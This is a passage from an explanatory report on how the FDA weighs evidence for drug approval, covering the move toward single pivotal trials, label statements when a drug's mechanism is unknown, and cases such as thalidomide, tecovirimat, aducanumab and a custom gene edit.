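The exceptions gradually became common. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* examined 273 new drugs and biologics (products such as vaccines and antibodies) from three periods between 1995 and 2017, and found that later approvals rested on fewer pivotal trials, which had less rigorous designs but ran longer. Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, report that the share of approvals supported by two pivotal trials fell from about 81 percent in the mid-1990s to about 53 percent in 2015–2017.

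Narayan and colleagues examined the novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 through 2024. They used the agency's approval documents to identify the trials supporting each decision and got the trial details from ClinicalTrials.gov, a federal registry of studies. In 2016, 59.1 percent of the drugs had three or more supporting trials. By 2024 only 5.6 percent did, and 69.4 percent had just one. The single-trial share was higher in 2021, at 76.5 percent. The decline was mostly in late-stage trials, and the researchers saw no increase in reliance on earlier studies to make up for it.

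Other counts support this finding. Kaplan, Koong and Irvin (2023), in *Food and Drug Administration novel drug decisions in 2017*, found that 19 of the 46 drugs approved in 2017, or 41 percent, rested on one trial. All three also worked on the 2026 study, so the two counts are not fully independent. But the research firm AgencyIQ put the share at 66 percent for 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*.

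The yearly averages that Narayan and colleagues report are less reliable than these percentages. Their mean falls from 3.41 trials per approval in 2016 to 1.39 in 2024, but jumps to 2.49 in 2023. They attribute the jump to one diabetes drug, Brenzavvy, which had nine trials, and calculate a mean of 1.85 without it. But one drug with nine trials could raise the average that much only if there were about 11 approvals that year, and the FDA's drug center approved 55 novel drugs in 2023. Narayan and colleagues probably averaged over the 6,763 registered studies in their database, since their test for a trend has 6,753 degrees of freedom, a number that depends on how many data points were used. If so, they counted a drug with many registered studies many times.

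The paper also reports that industry's share of the registered studies rose from 44.6 percent for drugs approved in 2016 to 80.4 percent for those approved in 2024. This could mean that fewer outsiders are checking companies' results. However, university and hospital researchers often study a drug after its approval, and they had had much less time to study the 2024 drugs.

Narayan and colleagues do not claim to know why the number of trials fell. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 encouraged the FDA to be flexible, but companies were also developing more drugs for cancer and rare diseases, and the pandemic disrupted both trials and reviews. The researchers also do not claim that patients are now at greater risk. They are still tracking withdrawals and boxed warnings (the most serious warnings on a label), and the newest drugs have not been in use long enough for a comparison.

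### The 2026 announcement

Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said in December 2025 that the agency would require one pivotal trial by default, according to Eglovitch's *This Week at FDA* (2025). He and Vinay Prasad, the head of the FDA's center for biologics, argued for the change in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February 2026.

Prasad and Makary agree that a second trial reduces false positives, from 250 to 6 per 10,000 useless drugs. They argue that this protection mattered most when developers tested substances with little biological promise and could not measure what those substances did in the body. Today, they write, companies work hard to establish a drug's mechanism, and reviewers can check whether the drug changed its target and the relevant blood markers. They consider this evidence part of the proof that a drug works.

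The odds calculation partly supports them, because good biological evidence makes a single trial more trustworthy. But they do not estimate how much more, and many drugs with a carefully studied target still fail in late trials. Their main example is imatinib, a leukemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on patients' blood counts. Its effect was so large that it later showed up in national death rates. A drug that powerful would pass almost any test, so the example is little help in judging drugs with modest effects, where a real benefit is much harder to distinguish from luck.

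Prasad and Makary also argue that the quality of trials matters more than their number. If the control group receives an outdated treatment, or the company chooses its statistical method after seeing the results, a second trial with the same faults will not help. They expect reviewers to examine one trial more closely than they could two. This is a good argument for better trials, but the FDA could ask for two good ones.

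The article says the FDA may still want more than one study, for example when a trial has some deficiency, when it measures a short-term or surrogate outcome (a measurement, such as a blood marker, used in place of how patients feel, function or survive), or when the drug has a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action". A drug like lithium would presumably fall into the last group. Under this policy, a company that could not explain how its drug worked could still win approval, but it would be more likely to need a second trial.

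### What the critics objected to

Several former officials objected more to how the FDA made the decision than to relying on single trials. Richard Pazdur, who had long headed the agency's cancer center, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the change and the way it became public were among his reasons for leaving in 2025. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked Al-Faruque what data lay behind the decision and whether anyone besides the two authors had taken part in it. He also wondered whether other countries would lower their standards in response. Califf thought it reasonable to have reviewers consider the other factors in the article, and noted that over half of approvals already rested on one trial plus supporting evidence. He was mainly concerned that a short journal article had no room for the clarifications such a policy needs.

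An industry expert who spoke to Al-Faruque anonymously doubted that the change would lower drug prices and said the FDA should reverse it if safety problems increased. The Worst Pills, Best Pills consumer newsletter pointed out that Prasad and Makary had predicted a "surge in drug development" without citing any evidence.

Others expected little to change. Kristen Hege, a former executive at Bristol Myers Squibb, told BioSpace that she had not run two trials for an approval since the 1990s, though she worked on cancer drugs, where one trial was already normal. The consultant Steven Grossman thought the FDA would probably still want two trials for common diseases. He thought the important change was that the FDA would now have to tell companies they needed a second trial, whereas companies used to have to persuade the FDA that one was enough.

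The announcement also raised a legal problem, because a journal article gives the public no formal way to comment. According to the International Bar Association's *FDA’s Departure from conventional policymaking procedures*, federal law requires the FDA to involve the public before implementing guidance that makes more than minor policy changes, unless this is not feasible or appropriate.

### The draft guidance and the acting commissioner's letter

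Prasad left the agency at the end of April and Makary in May, and Kyle Diamantas became acting commissioner. On June 22 the government published the revised draft of the FDA's guidance on substantial evidence, this time inviting comment. The draft would replace the 1998 guidance.

The draft describes two ways to win approval with one trial. A company can combine an adequate trial with strong confirmatory evidence, such as results from trials of the same drug in a related disease. Or it can combine a highly persuasive trial with more limited evidence from early studies. A highly persuasive trial needs features such as a clinically meaningful endpoint like survival, a very strong statistical result, consistent effects across groups of patients, and little missing data. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains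 that the trial has to be more persuasive when the confirmatory evidence is weaker or less direct. Mechanistic data can count as confirmatory evidence. The FDA may still ask for another trial if the first did not represent patients well or left doubts about safety.

The draft proposes a stricter threshold for drugs that seemed unlikely to work before the trial, but would let the FDA accept a result weaker than the usual 0.025 when prior knowledge or confirmatory evidence is strong. Arnold & Porter's lawyers suggest that companies ask for examples of both situations. Without examples, much will depend on how reviewers estimate a drug's chances before the trial, and two reviewers could reasonably disagree.

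Lawyers disagree about whether the draft makes one trial the default. Arnold & Porter's lawyers describe a single trial with confirmatory evidence as the new default. According to the analysis on Mondaq, the draft treats this as a routine route to approval but doesn't explicitly make it the default. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, said in many cases one good late-stage trial with confirmatory evidence would "generally be sufficient".

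In July, Diamantas added to the confusion with a letter to Diana DeGette, a Democratic congresswoman from Colorado who had complained about the FDA's habit of announcing policy in journals and podcasts. *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that he said two articles by Makary and Prasad did not state FDA policy. One, from December 2025, called for randomized trials of CAR T-cell therapies, which use a patient's own modified immune cells against cancer. The other, from November 2025, proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for treatments of very rare diseases. He also said companies should not treat as policy a question-and-answer document about priority vouchers, which promise a faster review.

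Al-Faruque's account does not list the February article on single trials among the disowned documents, and BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking* identifies the same two disowned articles. According to the Mondaq analysis, Diamantas cited only the FDA's guidance database as the place where the agency lists its policies. By that reasoning the February article was not policy either, but neither account reports that Diamantas said so. He didn't publish the letter, and BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary’s informal policy pronouncements* (2026) remarks on the irony of using a private letter to promise a return to proper channels.

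The comment period on the draft ran until September 22, and the FDA had apparently not issued a final version by early December. By then the agency was changing leaders again. Diamantas had resigned effective December 4, and the department had named Sara Brenner to replace him as acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). The 1998 guidance remains in place until the FDA finishes the new version.

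## What a drug's label says when the mechanism is unknown

A company that wins approval for a drug without knowing its mechanism must state on the label that the mechanism is unknown. The label has 17 numbered sections. Section 12 covers clinical pharmacology, which is how the drug affects the body and how the body processes it. Subsection 12.1 is headed "Mechanism of action".

### The rule behind subsection 12.1

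Section 201.57 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires the company to describe in subsection 12.1 of the label how the drug acts in people, as far as scientists have established it. The description covers several levels, from the receptor (a protein the drug binds to) through tissues and organs to the whole body. If the mechanism is not known, the subsection "must contain a statement about the lack of information".

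The company can satisfy the rule with one sentence stating that the mechanism is unknown. It does not have to explain why or promise to look for the mechanism.

The company can still tell doctors a lot about what the drug does. Subsection 12.2 covers pharmacodynamics, the measurable effects of a drug on the body. If a drug lowers blood pressure for unknown reasons, the company can use this subsection to report how far the pressure falls at each dose and how long the effect lasts, which a doctor choosing a dose needs to know more than the name of a receptor.

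A drug with an unknown mechanism may also lack an established pharmacologic class, which leaves doctors with less information. If a drug does belong to such a class, the half-page summary at the top of its label must name the class, and the warnings must include hazards that doctors would expect from it. A doctor who reads that a new drug is a beta blocker already knows roughly what it will do and which patients it might harm. Without a class, the doctor has only the drug's own record to rely on.

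### From the 1979 rule to the 2006 revision

The requirement to say when a drug's mechanism is unknown is older than subsection 12.1. FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drugs* (2000), a proposal to redesign the label, describes the history. Until the 1970s the agency required certain headings on labels but mostly did not specify what should go under them. In April 1975 it proposed detailed standards for each heading and a new section called "Clinical Pharmacology", and it finalized the rules in June 1979.

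The 1997 edition of the rule, *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drugs* in the Code of Federal Regulations, already had this requirement in slightly different words. If the drug's "pharmacological mode of action" was unknown, the label had to say that the information was lacking. This wording probably dates from 1979, because the main changes to the rule between then and 1997 concerned children and the elderly. The FDA said in the 1970s that it wanted to give doctors more specific and accurate information, and it was not reconsidering what a company had to prove.

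Under the 1979 rules, the clinical pharmacology section came second on the label, after the product description. The FDA moved it after asking doctors what they read. In a telephone survey in 1993 and 1994, office-based physicians said they mostly used the sections on dosage, contraindications, warnings, adverse reactions and precautions, and used clinical pharmacology relatively rarely. They usually consulted the label after tentatively choosing a drug. In a separate survey about vaccines, physicians rated clinical pharmacology among the least useful sections. The FDA therefore proposed to put it near the end, as the European Union already did, and to give mechanism its own subsection.

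FDA (2006) adopted the new format for drugs approved from June 30, 2001 onward, and for older drugs whenever a company applied for a new use or made another claim about effectiveness. Other old drugs stayed under the earlier rule, renumbered as section 201.80. That rule is still in force, and its sentence about an unknown mode of action remains in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug*, current to June 2026. The duty to disclose an unknown mechanism therefore applies to both old and new prescription drugs.

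Doctors probably lose little by skipping the statement about mechanism, but they lose more if the label omits doubts about whether the drug helps. When the FDA approves a use based on a surrogate endpoint, the rules require the label to describe any uncertainty about the expected benefit. *New Cancer Drug Approvals* (2025) compared the FDA's review documents with the labels of cancer drugs approved from 2019 to 2022, and found that the labels reported less than half of the important clinical trial uncertainties about benefits and harms.

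### What companies may not claim

Several rules prevent a company from filling subsection 12.1 with a merely plausible theory. The FDA collected them in its guidance *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016). The agency had issued a first draft in 2009 and a revised one in 2014, according to *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Labeling*, a report by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Guidance doesn't bind companies by itself, but the prohibitions below rest on binding regulations.

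Companies must avoid speculative claims about untested mechanisms, because such claims may be false or misleading. They must also avoid suggesting, without evidence, that a drug's mechanism makes it better than other treatments. Suppose a company's painkiller acts on a receptor that older painkillers don't act on. The company may describe the receptor if the evidence is good, but it must not claim that the drug therefore causes less addiction unless it has evidence about addiction.

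The FDA had already considered a similar request in the 2006 rulemaking, when a commenter wanted labels to include laboratory data on mechanism, partly because such data help distinguish one drug from another. The FDA agreed that companies must include the data where they are clinically relevant and essential to describing an established mechanism, but it ruled out using them as the basis for a clinical comparison between drugs.

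A company also may not use subsection 12.1 to hint at unapproved uses. If a drug is approved for arthritis and its mechanism suggests that it might also help with asthma, the company must leave out the asthma mechanism. If a drug works differently in two approved diseases, the FDA wants a summary for each. The company may also describe how the drug causes an important side effect, so a label can explain a side effect well without explaining how the drug helps patients.

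If a result in a test tube or an animal suggests that a drug works, but controlled clinical studies have not shown that the result matters for patients, the company ordinarily needs a waiver to include it on the label. Drugs against infections are an exception. Their makers may list microbes that the drug kills in the laboratory if they first state that the clinical significance is unknown.

In 2000 the FDA proposed to abolish this exception. It argued that long lists of susceptible microbes misled doctors despite the disclaimer, because killing a microbe in a dish does not show that enough of the drug reaches the infected tissue, or how long treatment should last. Doctors who guess wrong may also encourage resistance. Many commenters replied that laboratory data are sometimes the best guide available, such as for a rare infection or while a doctor waits for test results. The agency put off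 the decision in 2006, and the exception survives. Scientists often understand well how antibiotics act on microbes, yet the FDA still did not want doctors to infer from the mechanism that a drug would cure an infection.

These rules make it safer for a company to say that a drug's mechanism is unknown than to guess, since the FDA must refuse to approve a drug whose label is misleading.

### How companies word the admission

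Modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, has carried such a statement since the FDA first approved it. In the December 1998 label, *Provigil (modafinil)* (1998), the company Cephalon wrote that the "precise mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown", and the 2007 label, *PROVIGIL (modafinil) Tablets*, uses the same words. The newer-format label, reproduced by MedPath, a website about clinical trials, drops "precise" and describes the mechanism as "unknown". The old wording could suggest that scientists knew the outline of the mechanism and lacked only the details. Removing "precise" avoids that suggestion, although the change may have been only editorial.

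Cephalon had investigated how modafinil works. It reported in 2007 that the drug has weak to negligible interactions with eight types of receptor, including those for serotonin and dopamine, and that it keeps people awake much as amphetamine does, though the two drugs' profiles are not identical. In the 1998 label, it noted that prazosin, which blocks one of the receptors for noradrenaline, can weaken modafinil's effect. These findings rule out some simple explanations and suggest others.

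The claim on the label is also modest. According to Cephalon's *PROVIGIL (modafinil) tablets, for oral use, C-IV* (2022), the drug improves wakefulness in adults who are excessively sleepy because of narcolepsy, sleep apnea or shift work. In sleep apnea, a blocked airway repeatedly interrupts breathing at night. The label includes a warning to doctors that modafinil treats the resulting sleepiness but not the blockage.

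The FDA still approves drugs whose mechanisms are not fully understood. Within one week of September 2024, it approved three drugs whose labels leave substantial gaps. Two of them, arimoclomol (Miplyffa) and levacetylleucine (Aqneursa), treat Niemann-Pick disease type C, a rare inherited disorder that damages the brain. Scientists know which genes cause the disease and that patients' cells fail to move cholesterol properly. But according to their labels, the mechanism behind arimoclomol's clinical effects is unknown, and so is levacetylleucine's molecular target in the disease.

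The third drug, Cobenfy, combines xanomeline and trospium to treat schizophrenia. Its makers describe the mechanism in schizophrenia as unclear but say xanomeline probably works by activating two receptors in the brain, M1 and M4. On the label for the antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac), the company likewise describes the exact mechanism as unknown but presumes it is linked to the drug's blocking of the reuptake of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells.

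The FDA apparently accepts such presumptions, despite the ban on speculative mechanisms, because the first step of the mechanism is well tested, and as long as the company makes the doubt about the rest plain. Experiments have shown that fluoxetine blocks serotonin reuptake and that xanomeline activates the two receptors, but it is still a presumption that these actions relieve depression or schizophrenia.

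### Three meanings of "unknown"

The word "unknown" on a label can describe quite different states of knowledge.

For some drugs, such as levacetylleucine, scientists have not established the target, which is the molecule the drug acts on to produce its benefit. Without a known target, they cannot easily measure whether the drug is reaching the right place, search for a stronger version, or predict which other medicines will interfere with it.

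In other cases, researchers know the target but not how acting on it helps the patient. The FDA approved the epilepsy drug levetiracetam (Keppra) in 1999, and in 2004 researchers showed that it binds to SV2A, a protein on the small sacs from which nerve cells release their chemical signals. They compared a series of related compounds and found that the more tightly a compound bound to SV2A, the better it protected mice against seizures. This is strong evidence that SV2A matters, but nobody has fully explained how binding to it prevents a seizure, and the label still describes the precise mechanism as unknown. Chemists used the discovery to look for compounds that bind SV2A more tightly, and one of them, brivaracetam, was approved in 2016. Its label also describes the precise mechanism as unknown.

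Finally, scientists may disagree about which of several explanations is right. Lithium inhibits at least two enzymes in nerve cells. One recycles inositol, which cells use in signaling, and another, GSK-3, regulates many other proteins. Researchers have built a theory of lithium's effect on mood around each enzyme, but they disagree about which action, if either, steadies a patient's mood. They disagree less about modafinil. It blocks the dopamine transporter, a protein that clears dopamine from the space between nerve cells, and mice bred without this transporter do not become more wakeful on the drug. Many researchers find this evidence persuasive, but others think that additional systems contribute.

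The distinction affects how much a regulator can rely on biology. For levetiracetam, a reviewer could check that patients receive enough of the drug to occupy SV2A and treat that as modest support for a trial result. No such check is possible for levacetylleucine, so nearly all the confidence has to come from the patients' results. For lithium, a reviewer who relied on a single theory might pick the wrong one.

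### Thalidomide after 1998

When the FDA kept thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s, how it worked was almost entirely unknown. Researchers have since explained it in detail. The drug's return began by accident in 1964, when Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave it as a sedative to a leprosy patient who could not sleep for pain. The man had erythema nodosum leprosum, a complication of leprosy that causes painful, inflamed lumps in the skin, and the lumps cleared within days. Later studies confirmed the effect, and in July 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for this condition.

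Nobody could say with confidence why thalidomide worked. Laboratory studies in the early 1990s had shown that it reduces production of TNF-alpha, a protein that promotes inflammation, and hinders the growth of new blood vessels. The manufacturer, Celgene, suggested that the effect on TNF-alpha might explain how the drug worked, but said its action was not fully understood. Scientists had also proposed dozens of theories about how it caused birth defects, but had not settled on one.

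The FDA dealt with the danger by controlling who received thalidomide. Only registered doctors could prescribe it and only registered pharmacies could dispense it, and women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. To set these precautions, the FDA needed to know that the drug harms the fetus and at what stage of pregnancy, but not how it causes the harm.

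Doctors soon found a larger use for thalidomide. Because tumors need new blood vessels, a team in Arkansas tried the drug in 84 patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, who had mostly exhausted other treatments. The team reported in 1999 that about a third of them responded. After further trials, the FDA approved thalidomide for myeloma in 2006, in combination with the steroid dexamethasone.

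Thalidomide's main target was unknown until 2010, when Takumi Ito, Hideki Ando, Hiroshi Handa and their colleagues attached the drug to tiny beads, mixed the beads with extracts of human cells, and looked at which proteins stuck. They found cereblon, which is part of a protein complex that tags other proteins for destruction. To test whether thalidomide causes deformities through cereblon, they gave zebrafish and chick embryos an altered form of the protein that the drug cannot bind to. These embryos mostly did not develop the fin and limb deformities that thalidomide otherwise caused.

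That experiment linked cereblon to the birth defects but did not explain the benefit in cancer. Within four years, two other teams showed that lenalidomide, a close chemical relative of thalidomide, changes which proteins cereblon tags for destruction. With the drug present, cereblon tags Ikaros and Aiolos, two proteins that myeloma cells need to survive. In 2018 researchers found that thalidomide also causes the destruction of SALL4, a protein that embryos need for normal limbs. People born with a defective SALL4 gene can have malformations very similar to those caused by thalidomide. Small differences between species keep the drug from causing the destruction of SALL4 in mice, which helps explain why rodents had seemed to tolerate it.

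So the benefit in myeloma and at least much of the harm to embryos begin at the same protein, cereblon, and then diverge. Doctors had tried the drug in myeloma because of the idea about blood vessels, which turned out to explain at most a small part of the benefit. The trial results still held because they didn't depend on that idea. Patients with leprosy had the drug for 12 years before anyone identified cereblon, and they would have gained nothing if the FDA had waited for that discovery.

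The explanation was still useful because chemists now use it to design drugs that direct cereblon toward chosen proteins, and to test early on whether a candidate also destroys SALL4. They could not have learned how to design a safer drug from a trial showing that thalidomide worked.

### How many approved drugs nobody can explain

The most commonly cited estimate comes from *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané et al., 2012), which reported that about 7 percent of approved drugs supposedly had no known primary target and up to 18 percent lacked a well-defined mechanism of action. The second figure is higher because a drug can have a known target and still lack an explanation of how it works, as levetiracetam does.

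People who cite the 7 percent often leave out the researchers' later search for the missing targets. The researchers used software to predict what each drug might bind to by comparing its chemical structure with those of compounds whose targets were known. They then searched the literature and found that other scientists had already reported many of the predicted targets, but the databases had missed them. Only 13 FDA-approved drugs remained without a known target, and the researchers concluded that the number of such drugs was probably far smaller than people had reported.

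A count based on labels would give another answer. It would include levetiracetam and fluoxetine, because their labels call the exact mechanism unknown even though both drugs have well-established targets. The person counting would also have to decide how to classify a presumed mechanism like xanomeline's. Labels can also lag behind research, since a company may describe only an established mechanism and scientists may take years to agree on one.

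The figure also depends on which drugs are counted. A list of every medicine sold worldwide includes many old products that few people have studied, while a list of recent approvals includes many antibodies and cancer drugs designed around a chosen target. Drugs for psychiatric and neurological diseases probably raise the figure, because scientists understand little about how changes at a receptor affect mood or wakefulness.

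The 18 percent figure is more relevant to AI than the 13 drugs because it concerns whether anyone can explain a drug's effect, not just name the first protein involved. Few drugs are a complete mystery, though. Scientists know a great deal even about the drugs in the 18 percent, including their exact chemical structure, how long they stay in the body and often what they bind to.

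## When the FDA does ask for a mechanism

A company can usually win approval for a drug without knowing how it works, but in several situations the FDA wants to know how a treatment or a disease works. In one of them, this understanding is a legal condition of approval. More often, it is evidence that lets a company run fewer or smaller trials.

### Treatments that nobody can ethically test in people

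Researchers cannot infect volunteers with smallpox or expose them to nerve gas to see whether a treatment saves them, and they cannot plan a trial around an attack that may never happen. In May 2002 the FDA therefore issued regulations, commonly called the Animal Rule, that let it approve products against such threats on evidence from animals (FDA, 2002). The version for drugs is section 314.610 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The regulations cover only products against serious conditions caused by toxic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substances, and only when the company has no other route to approval.

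According to the FDA's *Animal Rule Information*, the agency relies on animal studies only when four conditions hold:

1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the product prevents or substantially reduces it.
2. The product works in more than one species that should respond as people would, or in a single species that researchers have studied well enough to predict the human response.
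3. The studies measure something clearly related to the benefit that people need, generally survival or the prevention of major illness.
4. Data on how the product moves through the body and acts on it, in animals and in people, allow the company to choose an effective human dose.

Understanding the mechanism helps a reviewer judge whether a result in animals will hold for people. Suppose a drug saves monkeys by shielding an enzyme that a nerve agent attacks. If people have the same enzyme and the agent attacks it in the same way, the drug will probably protect them too. If nobody knew why the monkeys survived, the reviewer couldn't rule out that the drug depends on something people lack. Even with a known mechanism, the company still has to run adequate and well-controlled studies in animals and test the drug's safety in people.

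The FDA approved tecovirimat (TPOXX) for smallpox this way in July 2018. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, so there were no patients to enroll. The drug blocks a protein the virus needs to form the coated particles that spread infection through the body. Researchers gave it to monkeys infected with monkeypox virus and rabbits infected with rabbitpox virus, both close relatives of the smallpox virus. Most of the treated animals survived, and most of the untreated ones died. The company tested the drug's safety in 359 healthy volunteers.

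After an approval under the rule, the company must study the product in patients if an emergency makes that feasible and ethical. Patients must also receive information explaining that the evidence of effectiveness came only from animals. The spread of mpox, the disease caused by monkeypox virus, gave researchers a partial test of tecovirimat. In a randomized trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, patients' sores healed no faster on the drug than on placebo. This doesn't show that the drug would fail against smallpox, because smallpox is far deadlier and the animal studies measured survival. But the result is disappointing for a drug that blocks the same protein in both viruses.

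The FDA lists 19 approvals under the rule up to October 2024, for products against nerve gas, cyanide, botulism, anthrax, plague, smallpox and radiation. Some are new forms or new uses of older medicines, such as the antibiotic ciprofloxacin for plague.

### Copies of biological drugs

Biological drugs such as antibodies come from living cells, and two manufacturers never make exactly the same mixture of molecules. Since 2010 the law has let a company sell a close copy, called a biosimilar, without repeating all of the original maker's trials. The company must show that its product is highly similar to the original and has no clinically meaningful differences in safety, purity or potency.

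Section 262(k) of title 42 of the United States Code also requires the copy to share the original's mechanism of action for the conditions of use on the proposed label, "but only to the extent the mechanism or mechanisms of action are known". Congress thus expected companies to copy some drugs whose mechanisms were unknown, and it did not require them to find those mechanisms.

Mechanism matters more when the company wants approval for a disease in which it has not tested the copy. Celltrion, a South Korean company, tested its copy of infliximab in rheumatoid arthritis and ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammation of the spine, but also wanted approval for Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, two inflammatory bowel diseases. Infliximab binds TNF-alpha, an inflammatory protein. In arthritis, binding free TNF-alpha probably accounts for most of the benefit. In bowel disease, infliximab may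 also work by attacking cells that carry the protein on their surface, and laboratory tests had found that the copy differed slightly from the original in this respect.

Health Canada approved the copy in 2014 but did not approve it for the bowel diseases until 2016. The FDA accepted the extrapolation when it first approved the copy in April 2016. If scientists had known exactly how infliximab works in the bowel, they could have said whether the laboratory difference mattered.

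In October 2025 the FDA proposed letting makers of many biosimilars skip the trial that compares the copy's effectiveness with the original's. One of the conditions is that scientists generally understand how the drug's measurable properties, such as how tightly it binds its target, relate to its effect in patients. Companies have run many of these trials, but the FDA argues that laboratory tests now detect differences between two versions of a drug more sensitively than a trial does.

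### Biological evidence beside a single trial

When a company relies on one pivotal trial, the law also requires confirmatory evidence, which can be mechanistic data. The FDA's 1998 guidance gives the example of replacing a clotting factor in people who bleed dangerously because their blood lacks it. A company with one clearly positive trial of the replacement can support the result by showing that lack of the factor causes the disease and that the injections restore the factor's activity in the blood.

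This evidence is much stronger than the usual finding that a drug hits its target, because doctors know what happens to people who lack the factor and can measure whether the patient now has it. A useless product would rarely pass this check, so passing it greatly raises the odds that the product works. A similar check would raise the odds much less for a drug that blocks one of many proteins involved in depression.

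A company can also submit useful mechanistic evidence without a full explanation. The FDA refused arimoclomol, the drug for Niemann-Pick disease type C, in 2021, wanting, among other things, more confirmatory evidence to accompany the single trial. A later owner of the drug resubmitted the application with more data, including laboratory studies of how arimoclomol acts on cells, and the FDA approved it in 2024. The laboratory work could make the trial result more believable without establishing which of the drug's actions helped the patients, so the label still lists the mechanism as unknown.

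### When a marker stands in for a benefit

Accelerated approval lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease before anyone has shown that patients live longer or feel better. The agency created this route in 1992, largely in response to AIDS. The company must show, in adequate and well-controlled studies, that the drug changes a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit. The company ordinarily has to confirm the benefit afterward, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if it does not.

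The FDA needs a reason to believe that changing the marker will help the patient. A marker can track a disease without causing it. People with lung cancer often have yellow fingers from smoking, but cleaning their fingers will not treat the cancer. The FDA's 2026 draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*, explains that judging a marker depends on understanding its role in the "causal pathway of the disease" and how the drug's effect relates to that process.

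Here the FDA is asking for knowledge about the disease, and the company may know less about how its drug works. A cancer drug that shrinks tumors by an unknown mechanism could qualify, because doctors have good reason to think that shrinking a tumor often helps the patient.

The most disputed case is aducanumab (Aduhelm), an antibody that Biogen developed for Alzheimer's disease. It removes amyloid plaques, clumps of protein that build up in patients' brains. Biogen ran two large trials of the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. With more data, the company found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 percent more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, the high dose had worked no better than placebo.

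In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. In June 2021 the FDA gave the drug accelerated approval anyway, because it judged that removing amyloid plaque was reasonably likely to slow the disease. Officials had told the advisers that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate, so the committee never voted on whether plaque removal could justify approval, and three of its members resigned after the approval.

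Genetic evidence supported the causal argument. Rare mutations that increase amyloid cause Alzheimer's in middle age, and another mutation that reduces it seems to protect against the disease. FDA officials also noted that across trials of several antibodies, greater plaque removal went with slower decline.

But aducanumab had reduced plaque in both of Biogen's trials, and patients had apparently benefited in only one. Critics could therefore point to direct evidence that the marker could improve without the patient improving. Several earlier drugs aimed at amyloid had also failed. The FDA's defenders could reply that patients in the negative trial had lost somewhat less plaque, and that fewer of them had received the full dose for long enough. This may explain the different results, but Biogen came up with the explanation after seeing them.

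Later evidence supports the general theory more than it supports the approval. In a trial of lecanemab, another antibody that clears plaque, patients declined 27 percent more slowly over 18 months, though the difference was again less than half a point on the 18-point scale. The FDA gave lecanemab full approval in 2023. Biogen abandoned aducanumab in 2024 before finishing its confirmatory trial, so it is still unclear whether that drug helps patients. A correct account of the disease would not have settled this, because the FDA also needed to know how much plaque a drug must remove, and how early, for patients to notice a benefit.

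### A treatment made for one child

KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency, a genetic disease in which the liver lacks an enzyme that helps dispose of ammonia. The body produces ammonia when it breaks down protein, and without the enzyme, ammonia builds up and can damage the brain or kill. Doctors and scientists in Philadelphia designed a gene-editing treatment to correct a single wrong letter in KJ's DNA. They tested it in cells and animals and gave him the first of three infusions in February 2025, about six months after starting work.

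KJ could then eat more protein and needed less medicine to control his ammonia. His doctors judged a liver biopsy too dangerous, so they did not confirm the edit directly. They inferred from his condition and laboratory results that the treatment had worked, and they cautioned that he needed longer follow-up.

A randomized trial of this treatment was impossible because there might be no other living patient with the same mutation. BioSpace's *New FDA draft guidance doubles down on expediting approvals* recounts that Prasad and Makary used KJ as their example when they announced a "plausible mechanism pathway" in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on November 13, 2025. They proposed that once a manufacturer had succeeded with several patients in a row, each with a different custom treatment, the FDA would move toward approving the product for sale.

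The FDA followed the article with draft guidance in February 2026. It dropped the word "pathway" in favor of "framework", and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) stresses that the legal standard stays the same. The company still needs substantial evidence of effectiveness. The FDA expects this to come from one adequate and well-controlled investigation plus confirmatory evidence, and it describes five elements:

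1. **A known cause.** The company identifies a specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality and shows a clear connection between it and the disease. Before treating anyone, it should have evidence that the patient's genetic variant plays a causal role.
2. **A treatment aimed at that cause.** The therapy acts on the abnormality itself or on a closely related step in the disease. The draft also allows for treatments that act further downstream, if the biological rationale is clear.
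3. **A well-documented natural history.** Doctors know how the disease progresses in untreated patients. Their records can take the place of a control group.
4. **Proof that the treatment hit its target.** The company confirms that it edited the gene or otherwise acted on the target. The evidence may come from patients or from the laboratory, which matters in cases like KJ's, where a biopsy is too risky.
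5. **Clinical improvement.** Patients get better, or their disease takes a better course than it would have without treatment.

Patients must also do better, even when the company knows the cause of the disease and the therapy hits its target. The company has to show that the improvement "cannot reasonably be attributed to alternative treatments or natural variability" in the disease. It can do this without a randomized control group, but it must explain why it could not have one. It compares each patient's condition before and after treatment, and the FDA recommends that it start observing patients while it is still developing the therapy. The first trial in people may also be the pivotal one.

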